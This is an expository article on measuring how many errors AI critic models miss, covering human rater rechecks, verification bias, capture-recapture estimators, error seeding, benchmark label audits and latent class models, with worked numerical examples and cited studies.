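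A second rater will probably notice a smaller share of errors than raters usually do, because the first rater has already caught most of the easy ones. Suppose that half of all errors are obvious, and raters notice 90% of them, while the other half are subtle, and raters notice 20%. A rater reading fresh answers notices 55% of errors. But among answers that one rater has marked flawless, eight out of nine remaining errors are subtle, and a second rater notices only 28%.

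### Selection, help and persuasion

Several things could have raised the rate from 6% to 24%. If the critic is any good, the answers it selected contained more errors than average. Raters also had a critique that described a problem and where to find it, which helps them notice real errors. The critique may also have persuaded them to mark down answers that were fine. McAleese and colleagues warn that invented bugs could mislead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

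The two percentages aren't enough to separate these effects. Of the 300 answers that Critic A flags in the invented example, 120 contain an error. Raters who notice 30% of errors would mark down 36 of the 300, or 12%, without seeing any critique. Selection alone therefore doubles the rate. The table lists three ways showing the critiques could produce a final rate of 24%.

| Scenario | Errors among 300 flagged answers | Marked down without critiques | Bad answers marked down with critiques | Clean answers marked down with critiques | Total with critiques |
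|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques help raters notice 60% of errors and mislead nobody | 120 | 36 (12%) | 72 | 0 | 72 (24%) |
| Critiques help raters notice 40% of errors and mislead them about 13% of clean answers | 120 | 36 (12%) | 48 | 24 | 72 (24%) |
| The critic flags answers at random, and its critiques only mislead | 60 | 18 (6%) | 18 | 54 | 72 (24%) |

In the last scenario, the critic is useless, and three quarters of the corrections it prompts would damage the training data. An evaluator who saw only the 6% and 24% figures could not distinguish this scenario from the first.

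Other evidence makes the last scenario unlikely for CriticGPT. The critic caught many inserted bugs, which were known to be real, although that test covered only code. McAleese and colleagues also used their reward models to rank flagged answers for review. When the answers with the highest-scoring critiques came first, contractors were more likely to catch a problem and saw fewer invented ones. Every contractor had a critique in view, so having help doesn't explain the difference. Persuasion might explain some of it, because the reward models predict contractors' ratings, and a critique that contractors rate highly may just be more convincing.

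The experiment is therefore good evidence that some answers marked flawless contain real errors, and reasonable evidence that the critic and its reward model can help decide which answers to recheck first, but it is not evidence about the critic's recall.

### Ratings that would separate the causes

Additional groups of ratings would show how much each cause contributes. The evaluator needs ratings of flagged answers without the critique, ratings of unflagged answers made with equal care, and ratings of clean answers shown with plausible but false critiques. In the second scenario above, the results would be:

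| Answers | What raters see | Marked down |
|---|---|---|
| 700 unflagged | answer only | 24 (3.4%) |
| 300 flagged | answer only | 36 (12%) |
| 300 flagged | answer and critique | 72 (24%) |
| 100 that specialists confirmed are clean | answer only | 0 |
| The same 100 clean answers | answer and a false critique | 13 (13%) |

Raters who don't see the critique mark down 12% of flagged answers and 3.4% of unflagged ones, a difference due to which answers were flagged. Showing them the critique raises the rate for flagged answers to 24%, partly by helping them find errors and partly by persuading them. The effect of the false critiques is due to persuasion alone, because there is no error for them to help raters find.

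The control also limits how much of the result persuasion can explain. If false critiques lead raters to mark down 13% of clean answers, then at most 39 of the 300 flagged answers were marked down for that reason, even if all 300 were clean. At least 33 of the 72 answers marked down must therefore contain a real error, and the true number is 48. To get a closer estimate, the evaluator has to adjudicate the accepted flags and correct for the adjudicators' mistakes. The control group should also have more than 100 answers, because 13 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 21%, which would lower the minimum from 33 to 9.

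Like the control flags used to test adjudicators, the false critiques should be as convincing as the critic's own mistakes. If the critic raises too few flags on clean answers, an evaluator can force it to quote a passage and object to it, as in CriticGPT's search procedure. One group of raters should see the clean answers with critiques and another group should see them without, since raters who have already judged an answer may stick to their verdict. The evaluator should assign raters to conditions at random, give them all the same instructions and time limit, and not tell them which answers the critic flagged.

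People can accept wrong advice without becoming less accurate, so it is important to compare ratings of the same answers with and without advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes an experiment on 122 questions that an AI model was unsure about. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, people adopted its incorrect answers more than half the time, yet they were 5.3 points more accurate than people without help, a difference that could be due to chance. People without help presumably got many of these questions wrong too. Counting how often raters accept false critiques would therefore overstate how often the critiques changed their judgment if they would have marked down some of those answers anyway.

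Saunders and colleagues faced the same problem in their study of summaries. People may accept a valid critique of a poor summary or a misleading critique of a good one, and their acceptance alone doesn't show which it was. The researchers therefore asked writers to hide flaws in summaries, record each flaw, and later judge other people's criticisms. Readers who saw model critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without help, so at least part of the critiques' effect was real help. The writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, about the same as the 73% for unassisted readers.

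However, assisted readers also made more criticisms, including 0.96 valid ones per summary, compared with 0.62 without help. The shares judged valid imply that invalid criticisms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. If every accepted criticism lowered a rating, the critiques would have caused more unjustified reductions as well as more justified ones.

How much raters defer to AI also depends on what it shows them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that raters given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Jain and colleagues found signs of this when they tested ten forms of AI assistance for fact-checkers. Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only its search results and selected evidence. A critique contains a verdict and an argument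 for it, so it resembles the assistance that caused over-reliance. An evaluator could test whether critiques have the same effect by showing some raters only the passage the critic quotes and any evidence it found, without its argument.

A design that takes less work collects two verdicts from each rater. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling speakers' attributes in several languages, annotators saw the model's output only after they had made their own judgment. This preserves an independent human verdict and shows who changed their mind, but not whether they were right to. Judging first may also make raters harder to persuade than if they had seen the critique from the start. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make a decision before seeing it.

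### Sampling the unflagged answers

Checking only the flagged answers leads to verification bias, as in prostate screening. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54% of 112 medical studies in major journals.

The remedy is to check a random sample of unflagged cases and scale up. If the critic wrote *R* correct flags and left *U* answers unflagged, and careful readers find *m* errors in *n* of those answers, then

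estimated recall = *R* / (*R* + *m* × *U*/*n*).

In the invented example, the 700 unflagged answers contain 80 errors. Readers carefully check 175 of them and find about 20 errors. Since 175 is a quarter of 700, this scales up to 80 errors, and Critic A's estimated recall is 120/200, or 60%, which is correct. The 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If the readers notice only half of the errors, the estimate rises to 75%.

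The estimate becomes unstable when the sample contains few errors. In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers work through an invented screening programme with 500 patients:

1. The scan looks abnormal for 100 patients. Doctors take biopsies from 75 of them and find disease in 50.
2. The scan looks normal for the other 400. Doctors take biopsies from 40 of them and find disease in five.
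3. Counting only patients with a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity of 91%.
4. Scaling up each group gives about 67 cases among patients with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones, so the sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%.

If the 40 biopsies had found two cases instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with one case and 100% with none. The correction is right on average, but a single patient can change the result by ten points or more. An evaluator who reads only 35 of Critic A's unflagged answers has the same problem. They would expect to find four errors, but finding two would give a recall of 75%, and finding six would give 50%.

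The sample has to be random, or the evaluator has to know each answer's chance of being selected. Picking unflagged answers that look suspicious would make the critic seem to have missed more errors than it did. Pooling flagged and unflagged answers without weighting them is also misleading. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) describes an audit of emotion labels in which GPT-5.6 Sol assessed 180 flagged items and 60 unflagged ones, and cautions that such a sample doesn't show how common errors are. The same mix from Critic A's data would contain about 79 errors in 240 answers, or 33%. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the full set gives the correct prevalence of 20%.

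### Equal care for flagged and unflagged answers

A subtler bias appears when raters check the two groups in different ways, a practice medical researchers call differential verification. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better check for positive results than for negative ones makes both recall and the share of healthy people correctly cleared look too high. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that in general the bias can go in either direction.

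This is easy to do by accident, because flagged answers come with a critique and unflagged ones don't. In the first scenario above, raters who see the critiques mark down 72 of Critic A's flagged answers, all correctly. Suppose raters without critiques then read all 700 unflagged answers and notice 24 (30%) of the 80 errors in them. The evaluator would calculate a recall of 72/96, or 75%.

If raters read both groups without critiques, they mark down 36 flagged answers and 24 unflagged ones, so the estimated recall is 36/60, or 60%. This matches the true recall even though the raters miss most of the errors, because they miss the same share in both groups. For measuring recall, checking both groups equally carefully can therefore matter more than checking them very carefully, but raters who notice few errors need to read more answers for a precise estimate.

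The cancellation fails if the errors that a critic misses are also harder for people to notice. If raters notice 30% of the errors in flagged answers but only 20% of those in unflagged ones, they find 36 and 16 errors respectively, and the estimated recall is 69%.

### Other rechecks of trusted labels

Researchers who use language models to look for mistakes in benchmarks must also choose which items to check. Benchmarks are sets of questions and reference answers that developers use to compare models. The reference answers are usually short labels, so they are easier to recheck than a chatbot's answers.

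Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked samples from fifteen well-known benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every item where at least one model's answer differed from the official one. In one item, somebody had 14 bags of cookies and the task was to give the number of bags, but the official answer was 2. The researchers call their error counts lower bounds because they couldn't find a bad item this way if every model gave the official answer.

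*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) took more care to keep the judges from being persuaded. Four language models relabeled 160 examples from each of four datasets, where the label indicates whether one text is consistent with another. Two of the researchers then judged every example where the models' combined label differed from the original, without seeing either label.

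| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Share of disagreements in which the models were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The last column shows the precision of the models' flags, which rose with the models' confidence. Flags made with more than 95% confidence were right over two thirds of the time. The experts saw neither label, so the models' verdicts could not have swayed them. But the researchers kept the original label wherever the models agreed with it, so any wrong label the models missed still counts as correct. By this standard, the models' recall is automatically 100%, and the true error rates could be higher than those in the table.

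Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, also assessed the unflagged items. They collected the answers of 114 models to questions from seven benchmarks. On a sound question, stronger models should match the official answer more often than weaker ones, while on a mislabelled question they should match it less often. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, describes this relationship with a curve:

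probability that a model matches the official answer = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*)).

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* the question's difficulty and *a* how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases, so the probability moves from *c* for very weak models to *d* for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with *d* = 1, so that the strongest models always match the official answer, and once with *d* = 0, so that they never do. They flag the question if the second curve fits better.

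The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items. In one of them, which was about Japanese business etiquette, the answer labelled as better said that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective (meaning more than one answer was acceptable), compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. The method is also good at ranking items for review. Leaving out subjective items, 95% of the 200 it ranked highest were mislabelled.

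The method finds about 56% of the bad items (its recall), even though only 3% of the items it leaves unflagged are bad. There are about 21 times as many unflagged items as flagged ones, so that 3% is roughly 550 bad items, compared with about 708 among the flagged items. Since the published 3% is rounded, the recall could be anywhere from about 53% to 61%.

Even that range assumes that the verdicts are right, and they came from a model, GPT-5.4, which read strong models' arguments for and against each official answer and decided whether the label was correct. It may accept the same wrong answers as the models whose responses the method uses, and the method can't flag an item if strong models agree with its wrong label. Such errors would be missing from both the 81% and the 3%, which would make the recall look too high. Land and Bikel found that removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly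 changed the ranking, but they note that this doesn't rule out biases that all the models share. They also assumed that the labels of 165 difficult science questions written by experts were correct. The method flagged six of these, apparently because stronger models tended to choose the same plausible wrong answer.

### Reading every item

The most direct solution is for people to read everything without seeing the critic's output. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, did this for two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. They read 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from a part of MALLS that its creators had described as human-checked. They found wrong translations in 42.5% of the FOLIO items and 42% of the MALLS items. For example, one MALLS sentence says that a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable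 activities, but its formula means that every relaxing vacation includes them.

The FOLIO figure depends on what counts as one item. An item can be a single sentence or a story of about six sentences, and a story counts as wrong if any part of it is wrong. If each wrong item contains only one wrong sentence, about 18% of the sentences are wrong.

Two reviewers with training in logic each read half of the items and then checked the other's half. They disagreed on 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items about whether the original formula was correct, and settled these cases by discussion. The second reading was probably not fully independent. A note published with one correction mentions removing parentheses that the previous reviewer had added, so the second reviewer could see the earlier edits to that item. These figures do not include errors that both reviewers missed.

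Brunello and colleagues also had language models judge each original formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Because people had read every item, the models' recall can be calculated directly instead of estimated from a sample. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, accepted about half of the FOLIO formulas, and more than 97% of those were right, so it accepted at most about four wrong ones. If "incorrect" and "uncertain" both count as flags, it flagged roughly 113 of the 117 wrong formulas, a recall of about 96%. About 82% of the formulas it flagged were wrong.

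Evaluators should expect much worse results on open-ended answers, because logical formulas are short and the model had a list of what each symbol meant. High precision was also easier to achieve because nearly half of the formulas were wrong. Brunello and colleagues also tested the models on 213 exercises from a logic course, using translations that an automatic checker had verified. Following the models' advice introduced errors into at most 5% of these items. The researchers recommend checking on a small sample that the model rarely rejects correct items before using the method on new data.

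## Estimating missed errors from the overlap between critics

When several critics read the same answers, we can roughly estimate how many errors they all missed by comparing the errors each one found.

### Pooling findings and reading a subset in full

The simplest approach is to pool the critics' findings, have people check them, and count each critic's confirmed errors as a share of the pool. Suppose Critic B reads the same 1,000 answers as Critic A and finds 100 of the 200 real errors, including 60 that Critic A also found. Together they found 160, so Critic A's 120 are 75% of the pool, although its recall is only 60%. A critic's share of the pool can't be lower than its recall, because the pool leaves out errors that every critic missed.

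People can see how much the pool leaves out by reading a small part of the data exhaustively. *ABCD-LINK* (Basch, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2025) did this for links between sentences rather than for errors. A link might connect a peer-review comment to the sentence in the paper that it criticises. One automatic method ranked sentences by similarity, and another had a language model filter that ranking. Annotators accepted 73% of the links that both methods suggested, 57% of those only the filtered method suggested, and 30% of those only the plain ranking suggested. They also accepted 6% of randomly chosen pairs, which suggests that the pool was missing links.

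These acceptance rates don't measure the recall of either method, so the researchers had every link labelled in about 10% of the data. The labelling found 102 links in the peer reviews and 80 in a second set of news articles. The filtered method had found 59% of the links in the reviews and 77% of those in the news articles.

To estimate Critic A's recall, specialists could read 100 of the 1,000 answers in full. They would expect to find 20 errors, 12 of which Critic A had flagged, so the estimated recall would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 78%. Sampling only the unflagged answers takes less reading, but an evaluator can use a fully read subset to test any number of later critics. The list of errors in that subset would still omit any that the specialists missed.

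### From counting fish to counting errors

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between critics to estimate how many errors are outside the pool. The method comes from ecology, where Petersen used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and Lincoln developed it independently in 1930 for waterfowl (Webster and Kemp, *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, 2013). Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish, marks them and releases them, then later catches 80 fish and finds that 20 are marked. A quarter of the second catch is marked, so the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the population, which would be about 400.

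With critics, finding an error takes the place of catching a fish. Critic A found 60 of Critic B's 100 errors, or 60%. If it finds the same share of all errors, its own 120 are 60% of the total, and the total is 200. In general, if two critics find *n*₁ and *n*₂ real errors and share *m* of them, then

estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Dividing *n*₁ by this total gives Critic A's estimated recall, which simplifies to *m*/*n*₂. The calculation therefore scores Critic A on the list of errors that Critic B found, and that list has the same weakness as any other list of known errors.

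The simple formula is unreliable for small numbers and gives no answer at all when the critics share nothing. Chapman's version from 1951 avoids dividing by zero:

estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1.

For Critics A and B, the estimated total is 199 errors, with a 95% interval from about 177 to 221. This puts Critic A's recall between 54% and 68%.

Webster and Kemp found that Chapman's estimate is often too low, especially when the overlap is small. They calculated the exact average number of missed items, assuming that all totals are equally likely in advance and that each searcher stops after a fixed number of finds. For Critics A and B, this average is 43 missed errors, compared with Chapman's 39 and the true 40. But if two critics find 12 and 10 errors and share three, Chapman's formula gives 16 missed errors, the simple formula gives 21, and Webster and Kemp's gives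 80. Three shared errors are too few to support any of these estimates.

Software engineers took up the idea in the 1970s, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). In 1972, Mills proposed planting errors in a program, and a year later Basin proposed comparing the errors that two testers found instead. In the early 1990s, Eick and colleagues applied the method to inspections, in which several people read a design document separately before meeting to discuss it. They didn't know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

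### Confirming and matching the flags

The formula requires confirmed errors, not raw flags. Critic A wrote 300 flags. If Critic B wrote 250, and the only flags they share are the 60 real errors both found, using all the flags gives 300 × 250 / 60 = 1,250 errors in 1,000 answers. Even a few wrongly accepted flags inflate the estimate. The imperfect adjudicators from the earlier example, who accept 95% of right flags and 10% of wrong ones, would credit Critic A with 132 errors and Critic B with 110, with 57 real errors credited to both. The estimate would rise from 200 to 255.

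The evaluator also has to recognise when two critics describe the same error. If the evaluator fails to match 10 of the 60 shared errors, the estimate rises to 240. Matches are easy to overlook in long texts, where one mistake can show up in several places. In the data that Briand and colleagues used, two people went through the inspectors' lists to merge duplicates.

Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, offer a method for cases where matching is impossible. It needs only the number of defects that each inspector finds in each item. If both inspectors tend to find more defects in the same items, their counts carry information about the underlying number:

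estimated defects per item = (average count of inspector 1 × average count of inspector 2) / covariance of the two counts.

The covariance measures how much the two counts rise and fall together. In a simulation with 100 items and an average of 10 defects in each, the estimate was typically off by about 2.5 defects.

The method also assumes that the number of defects follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If some texts are much worse than others, the variance will be larger. With a variance twice the mean, the formula gives only half the true number of defects.

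### Easy and hard errors

The estimate of 200 was right because Critic B was equally likely to find an error whether or not Critic A had found it. In practice, some errors are easier for every critic to find. Suppose that 100 of the 200 errors are easy, and Critic A finds each with probability 0.9 and Critic B with probability 0.8. The other 100 are hard, and the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. The critics still find 120 and 100 errors on average, but they now have 78 in common (72 easy and 6 hard). The estimate falls to 120 × 100 / 78 = 154, and Critic A's recall appears to be 78%.

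This happens because 80 of the 100 errors that Critic B found are easy, so Critic A does better on them than on errors in general. Together the two critics found 142 errors and missed 58, but the formula estimates that they missed only 12. The interval around Chapman's estimate, from 144 to 163, is narrower than before and excludes the true total of 200.

Shared training can have the same effect as shared difficulty. If two language models learned the same misconception from similar data, both will overlook errors that depend on it. Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more strongly correlated among larger and more accurate models.

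Critics that specialise have the opposite effect. Suppose Critic A is good at finding factual errors and poor at finding faulty reasoning, while Critic B is the reverse.

| Relationship between the critics | Shared errors | Estimated total | Critic A's estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated finds | 60 | 200 | 60% |
| The same errors are easy for both | 78 | 154 | 78% |
| Errors easy for one are hard for the other | 42 | 286 | 42% |

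In all three cases, Critic A finds 120 of 200 errors and Critic B finds 100. Pairing a model with a human reviewer might produce some of this specialisation. Nguyen and colleagues compared reviews of the same papers and found that people wrote 80% of the comments about matters such as novelty, but only 39% of comments overall.

Two critics' counts are not enough to determine which row of the table applies. As Ge, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), cases that no source caught are always missing from the data, so estimates rest on assumptions about dependence between sources that we cannot test from the data.

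### What more critics can repair

If the evaluator can tell easy errors from hard ones, applying the formula to each group separately solves the problem. The easy errors give 90 × 80 / 72 = 100 and the hard ones give 30 × 20 / 6 = 100, for a correct total of 200. But the estimate for hard errors depends on only six errors that both critics found. Three would give an estimate of 200, and nine would give about 67.

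Another approach is to add critics and see how many of them find each error. Chao's estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, uses the errors that exactly one or two critics found, because these are probably the most similar to those that nobody found. With *t* critics, *f*₁ errors that only one found and *f*₂ that exactly two found,

estimated missed errors = ((*t* − 1)/*t*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

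Suppose Critic C finds 70 of the easy errors and 30 of the hard ones. On average, 53 errors are found by exactly one critic, 55 by two, and 52 by all three, so the pool contains 160. Chao's estimator adds 17 missed errors, for a total of 177. This is still too low, but much closer than the simple formula's 154. With Critics A and B alone, Chao's estimator would have given 155. When critics differ only in general ability and errors only in difficulty, its estimate is best read as a minimum.

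The jackknife estimator is simpler. It takes the number of distinct errors found and adds (*t* − 1)/*t* times the number that only one critic found, where *t* is the number of critics. A third option is a log-linear model, which estimates the dependence between each pair of critics. With three critics, it has to assume that the dependence between any two is the same whether or not the third found the error.

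| Method | Estimated total | Critic A's estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between Critics A and B | 154 | 78% |
| Chao's estimator, three critics | 177 | 68% |
| Jackknife, three critics | 195 | 61% |
| Log-linear model, three critics | 212 | 57% |
| Truth | 200 | 60% |

The jackknife happens to do best here, but an evaluator who didn't know the truth couldn't tell which of 177, 195 and 212 was closest. The log-linear model can also be far off. If Critic C instead found all the easy errors and half the hard ones, the model would estimate a total of 312.

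None of these methods can reveal errors that no critic can find. If the answers contained another 100 such errors, all the counts, and therefore every estimate in the table, would stay the same, but Critic A's true recall would fall to 40%.

The estimators can still be useful for deciding when to stop searching. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) applies Chao's estimator to document searches in which a model proposes documents and people judge their relevance. The search stops when people have found enough of the estimated number of relevant documents. This worked well in simulations on several datasets.

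### Scaling up by planted errors

Mills's method, error seeding, uses planted errors in place of a second critic's finds. Critic A caught 75 of 100 planted errors and found 120 real ones. If it caught the same share of the real errors, there are 120 × 100 / 75 = 160 real errors in total.

This estimate implies a recall of 120/160, or 75%, which is the same as the catch rate, so seeding adds no new information about recall. It can be used to estimate how many errors remain in the data, but here the estimate is 40 and the true number is 80, because the planted errors were easier for Critic A to find than the real ones. Briand and colleagues cite the same objection from Musa and colleagues, who argued in the 1980s that seeded software defects are much easier to find than natural ones.

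The overlap between critics gives an estimate of 154, which is too low because Critic B mostly found easy errors. Seeding gives 160, which is also too low because the specialists mostly planted easy errors. An evaluator who got both estimates might mistake their agreement for confirmation.

In the earlier example, scaling up each type of error separately brought the seeding estimate to 191. Litvak suggests using the real errors found by the best review system, or by all systems together, to get more errors of each type to scale up. But he concludes that this probably won't work yet, because there are some types of error that no system catches.

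### Tests on planted errors

Because the number of planted errors is known, they can also be used to test capture-recapture itself. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 planted errors, and adding two commercial tools brought the total to 93, leaving only the seven omissions. If the nine model configurations in the main results had missed errors independently, they would together have missed about one error in 2,000 rather than nine in 100.

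Litvak ran the general models three times on the same papers and found that the repeat runs caught no additional errors. If a second run of the best model catches the same 71 errors as the first, the overlap formula estimates the total as 71 × 71 / 71 = 71, which implies that no errors were missed, even though both runs missed 29.

Nguyen and colleagues ran six models in the same review system. Each model caught between 33.0% and 71.6% of the planted errors, and together they caught 83.3%. If their misses had been independent, together they would have caught 99.3%.

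The researchers don't report the overlap between each pair of models, but their figures set a lower limit on it. GPT-5.5 caught 71.6% of the errors and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 68.1%, and together they caught at most 83.3%. They must therefore have at least 56.4% of the errors in common, so the overlap formula would give at most 86% of the true total. However, much of the shortfall could come from the invalid or ambiguous errors on the list, if critics rightly ignored most of them.

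*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the most useful data. It reuses the 30 Korean texts and their 150 planted errors from the earlier study of fresh-session reviews, compares the reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 with those by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reports enough counts to apply the overlap formula.

In the first run, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, both working from the text alone. They shared 35, so the formula gives 56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102 errors, about a third too few. By this estimate, the two models missed 17 errors, but they actually missed 65. The estimate also puts Claude's recall at 55%, when it was 37%.

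Two reviews by the same model give an even worse estimate. Claude's other two runs found 37 and 29 errors, with 21 in common, so the estimated total is 51.

| Reviews | Errors found by each | Shared | Estimated total | Planted or listed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.4, first run | 56 and 64 | 35 | 102 | 150 |
| Claude, second and third runs | 37 and 29 | 21 | 51 | 150 |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 on news articles | 24 and 33 | 20 | 40 | 43 |

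The last row comes from a smaller test on 12 news articles, with 43 errors taken from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It pools the errors each model found over three reviews. The estimated total is close to 43, but the formula still gives fewer than three missed errors, when the two models together missed six.

Pooling more models also gives the misleading impression that few errors remain. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro to the models in the first row raised the number of errors found from 85 to only 87. An evaluator who stopped there because the new critic added so little would have missed 63 of the 150 errors.

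Song mainly asked whether a second review should come from a different model. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. The gain of 14 points has a 95% interval from 6.7 to 22.0, but this pair of runs was among the best of the available combinations. Compared with two reviews by GPT-5.4, the mixed pair gained only 4.1 points, which could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model from Claude. A check on another benchmark with older models found no clear benefit from mixing.

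Different models did overlap less. Two Claude reviews of the same text had on average 52.2% of their combined finds in common. The figure was 46.1% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 36.5% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of this difference may come from the models' different catch rates, though. Even the mixed pair in the first row shared more errors than independent critics would have.

Song matched flags to planted errors with a program that nobody had checked by hand. If the program misses matches at random, the estimate stays about the same, because the missed matches reduce *n*₁ × *n*₂ and *m* in the same proportion. If it misses the same errors for both critics, perhaps because the descriptions of those errors are hard to match, the estimate omits them, as if no critic could find them. Part of the shortfall could therefore come from the matching.

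Using such a test to correct later estimates can make them worse if they are for a different kind of text. In the first row, the known total is 1.46 times the estimate. Multiplying the estimate for the news articles by 1.46 gives 58 errors, but the known total is 43.

### Tests in software inspection

Software researchers have more experience with these methods than anyone working on AI critics. Briand and colleagues tested them on eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. People had made or found these defects while developing the documents, and the experimenters had put them back in. Six to eight professionals from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center read each document independently. The researchers combined the readers' results in different ways to see how the estimates changed with the number of readers.

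The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough, and some estimates were far too low. The researchers recommend the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. They also tried to correct the estimates using errors from earlier inspections, but found theoretical limits to this, which their data confirmed.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimated the number of remaining faults. Their readers checked a text containing 38 language errors. The estimate improved, but was still too low, when they separated the errors found by more than 40% of readers from the rest. It was too high when they separated the errors found by only one reader. The review *Capture-recapture in software inspections after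 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that most evaluations favour the jackknife, but that there are few reports of these methods being used in practice.

A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of an organisation that repeats an inspection if it found less than 57% of the defects. If an inspection finds 20 of 30 defects, or 67%, an estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24 and the share found at 83%, and the document passes at either figure. If the inspection finds only 15 defects, the same bias raises the apparent share from 50% to 63%, and the document passes when it shouldn't.

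The researchers simulated 48 combinations of easy and hard defects and of weak and strong inspectors. For two inspectors, Chapman's formula led to the best decisions overall, and did better than the usual practice of never repeating an inspection. When critics tend to find the same errors, the overlap estimate of recall is usually too high, which suggests using it only to show that a critic falls short. If an evaluator needs a recall of at least 80% and the estimate for Critic A is 78%, Critic A fails. An estimate of 90% would not be enough to show that it passes.

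### A random sample in place of the second critic

Ge and colleagues avoid the problem of dependence by replacing one of the sources with an accurate check of a random sample. They wanted to estimate how many breast cancer patients in Atlanta had suffered a recurrence. Hospital reports flagged some patients who hadn't had one and missed some who had. The researchers drew 200 patients at random from a cancer registry, and trained staff checked their medical records. Random selection ensured that the choice of patients didn't depend on whether the hospitals had reported them.

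Their formula also corrects for false flags:

estimated total = precision × number of flags + (missed cases in the sample / share of the population in the sample).

To apply it to Critic A, specialists read a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 answers. On average, Critic A has flagged 60 of these, and the specialists find that 24 of the flags are right, a precision of 40%. They also find 16 errors that Critic A missed. The estimated total number of errors is 0.4 × 300 + 16/0.2 = 200, which matches the true total whether the missed errors are easy or hard.

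If the evaluator has already confirmed which of the 300 flags are right, the 95% interval runs from about 165 to 235. Scaling up the 40 errors in the sample without using the other flags would give about 150 to 250.

The random sample only makes the choice of answers independent of the critic. As with a sample of unflagged answers, the estimated total is still too low if the specialists overlook some errors the critic missed.

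## Inferring accuracy from patterns of agreement alone

The overlap methods work only after someone has confirmed the critics' flags, but latent class models need only a record of which critic flagged which answer. They treat whether each answer is faulty as a hidden variable and estimate it together with each critic's recall and false-alarm rate.

Inferring critics' accuracy from their agreement alone depends on one strong assumption, that their mistakes are unrelated. If so, critics can flag the same answers more often than chance would predict only because some answers really are faulty, and the amount of extra agreement shows how well the critics tell faulty answers from clean ones. Medical statisticians use models based on this assumption for diseases that have no definitive test.

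### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

The classic method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They applied it to five anaesthetists who had rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. For critics, it works as follows:

1. Guess which answers are faulty, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the prevalence and each critic's recall and false-alarm rate.
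3. Use these rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be faulty, given who flagged it.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting an answer that is 90% likely to be faulty as 0.9 of a faulty answer and 0.1 of a clean one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. If *p* is the prevalence, *x* the probability of this combination of flags on a faulty answer, and *y* its probability on a clean one, then

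probability that the answer is faulty = *px* / (*px* + (1 − *p*)*y*).

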